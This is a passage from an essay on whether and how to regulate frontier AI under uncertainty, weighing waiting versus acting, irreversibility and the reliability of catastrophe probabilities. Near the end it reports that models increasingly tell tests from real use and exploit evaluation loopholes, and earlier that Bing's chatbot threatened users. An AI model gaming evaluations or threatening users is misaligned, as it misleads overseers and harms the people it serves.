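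AI has warning signs of this kind too. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 410*, describes a test of practical virology on which human experts with internet access correctly answered 22.1 percent of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent. To use invented numbers again, if such a result was twice as likely if AI was risky as if it was safe, it would raise a person's confidence that AI was risky from 50 to 67 percent. That is a far bigger change than three quiet years make to a small risk. Someone who thinks the test is weak evidence about real weapons would choose a ratio closer to one and change their mind less.

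If California had adopted SB 1047 and no catastrophe had followed, people would still be arguing about why. The commenter on Aaronson's post noted that the bill might have worked, or the technology might never have been dangerous, in which case the cost was wasted. The commenter suggested checking whether catastrophes happened in places without the law. This method works badly for frontier AI, though it would be reasonable for a law on local factories. AI developers sell the same model almost everywhere, so precautions taken for California would also protect people elsewhere.

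According to Clark, a policymaker who spends years passing a law may avert a disaster that most people had never heard of and few expected. The policymaker then becomes known for having done something, but there is no good way to tell whether it was right.

### Is it better to wait for evidence?

Critics such as Ball wanted lawmakers to wait until they had clear evidence of danger. Waiting can be better than acting even when a rule passes the cost test, because the government might learn that the rule is unnecessary and avoid paying for it. The value of waiting depends on whether anyone is learning in the meantime and whether the government can undo its choice.

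For example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI carries a 2 percent annual risk of a $500 billion catastrophe, and an 80 percent chance that it carries none. Research will settle the question within a year. The safety plan costs $200 million a year and removes a fifth of the risk, so if AI is dangerous, the plan prevents $2 billion of losses a year on average. Over ten years, the choices compare as follows.

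| Policy | Average benefit minus cost |
|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now and keep it for ten years | $2.0 billion |
| Wait a year, then adopt it only if AI is dangerous | $3.24 billion |
| Adopt it now and repeal it after a year if AI is safe | $3.44 billion |

Adopting the rule immediately is best if the government can repeal it, but waiting is better if the rule is permanent, because the government avoids ten years of costs in the more likely case that AI is safe. So Clark's remark that policy is a ratchet matters more here than whether GPT-4 was dangerous. If he is right, caution about regulating makes sense even for people who take the risk seriously.

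The table applies only if a year of waiting brings an answer. If no one does the research, the government loses the first year's net benefit, about $200 million on these figures, and then faces the same choice again. The NTIA's 2024 plan for open-weight models was a serious attempt to wait and learn. The government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act once the risks were large enough. But the agency admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. Carrying out the plan would have required new staff and new sources of information.

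OpenAI preferred to learn by releasing models. In February 2023 Altman wrote that the company would deploy less powerful versions first, so that it would not have just "one shot to get it right", and Bailey endorsed this as the normal way technology advances. This approach works when mistakes are small and other people hear about them. That same month Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine, running on an early version of GPT-4, that threatened some of its users. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft fixed the problem and moved on without publishing a report on the cause. Other developers and officials therefore learned much less from the episode than they could have.

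Casper and colleagues think it is self-defeating to reject transparency rules for lack of evidence, since those rules would help produce it. Like the other benefits of reporting, this benefit does little to justify licensing or a pause.

People on both sides warn of harm that can't be undone. Advocates of restrictions point out that nobody can recall published weights or bring back the victims of an attack. That is a good reason to delay a release while testing continues, because a developer can end a delay at any time. But the concentration of power that Howard feared could be permanent too. He thought the few groups with full access to very powerful models could become "more powerful than any state", and they would then be able to stop anyone from changing the rules. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor raise a less dramatic worry, that regulation can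 freeze business models and product categories before anyone knows which ones work.

Irreversibility is therefore a reason to prefer choices that a government or developer can take back, though it doesn't settle whether to regulate. Examples include a reporting duty with an expiry date and a short delay before a developer publishes weights. A permanent ban and an untested open release remove the chance to correct a mistake.

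### Can anyone put a number on the risk?

All of these calculations require a probability of catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has one worth using. They deal mainly with human extinction, but most of their argument also applies to lesser catastrophes that have never happened.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability of AI catastrophe. An insurer estimates the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, but there are no such records for AI catastrophes. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. The only way left is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as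 "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Expert judgements of the risk from AI vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12 percent or higher, while a quarter of the forecasters put it close to zero, at least a hundred times lower.

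A forecaster's track record can't settle who is right either, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second might put a one-in-a-million risk at 1 percent, which is 10,000 times too high. If both made forecasts for events of every likelihood, they would differ on only about one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. Under a standard scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

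The mathematics depends on adding up scores across all kinds of events. Looking only at the events to which the second forecaster gave 1 percent would be quicker. If 2,000 of them had true probabilities spread evenly between zero and 1 percent, about 10 would happen, rather than the 20 implied by the forecaster's numbers. That gap is large enough for people to detect a habit of exaggerating small risks, contrary to the essay, but they would need thousands of comparable cases. Skill at forecasting those cases might not carry over to AI, which is the stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection.

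Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about applying the formula to enormous possible losses. If L in the earlier example were $500 trillion instead of $500 billion, the break-even probability for the safety plan would fall from one in 500 to one in 500,000. No one can tell whether the risk is above or below that, so the formula would justify almost any precaution. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes it rational to believe.

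A reader commenting on the essay asked whether uncertainty doesn't count against both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a judgement about an unprecedented event. They answered a similar point by saying that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. This is a defensible political principle, but it can't show that the risk is low.

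Defenders of forecasting add that people who avoid numbers still make estimates, but vaguer ones. A politician who calls a risk "negligible" must mean that it is below some level. Numbers also let people see when opinion is moving. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine was 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and 70 percent on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. This case shows that the chance of an event with no close precedent can sometimes be estimated, but it doesn't show that forecasters can predict an AI catastrophe, because here they could follow troop movements from week to week.

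A wide disagreement also matters less for some rules than for others. Suppose one person puts the annual risk at 0.02 percent and another at 2 percent. Under the break-even figures given earlier, both should support the reporting duty (0.01 percent) and oppose the pause (20 percent). They would disagree only about the audited safety plan (0.2 percent). Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute they recommend "evidence-seeking policies", a phrase Casper and colleagues also use.

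When a commenter compared SB 1047 to regulating the first car makers before anyone had died in a crash, Aaronson replied that anyone who found the danger ridiculous should be happy to accept liability, since a company would pay significantly only if serious harm occurred. This is a strong argument for liability because people can accept it without agreeing on how likely harm is. It is less convincing for SB 1047 as a whole, which would have required companies to write plans and pay auditors even if nothing went wrong.

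The remaining dispute is about how much evidence a government needs before it adopts a burdensome policy. Casper and colleagues quote an article by Bommasani and 16 other researchers, who wanted risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopted "highly committal policy". The standard applies only to policies that are hard to reverse or very restrictive. Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and an unprecedented danger produces no data until it occurs. They also note that the article did not list five of the 17 researchers' ties to AI companies. That is a reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't refute the standard.

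The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this problem as an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Casper and Kapoor helped write it, and Narayanan was an adviser. The report takes no position on which mistake is worse, but one of its findings weakens the case for waiting. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities. ARC's difficulty in 2023 was that it lacked the final version of GPT-4, but a tester in 2026 could have a model's final version and still get a misleading result.
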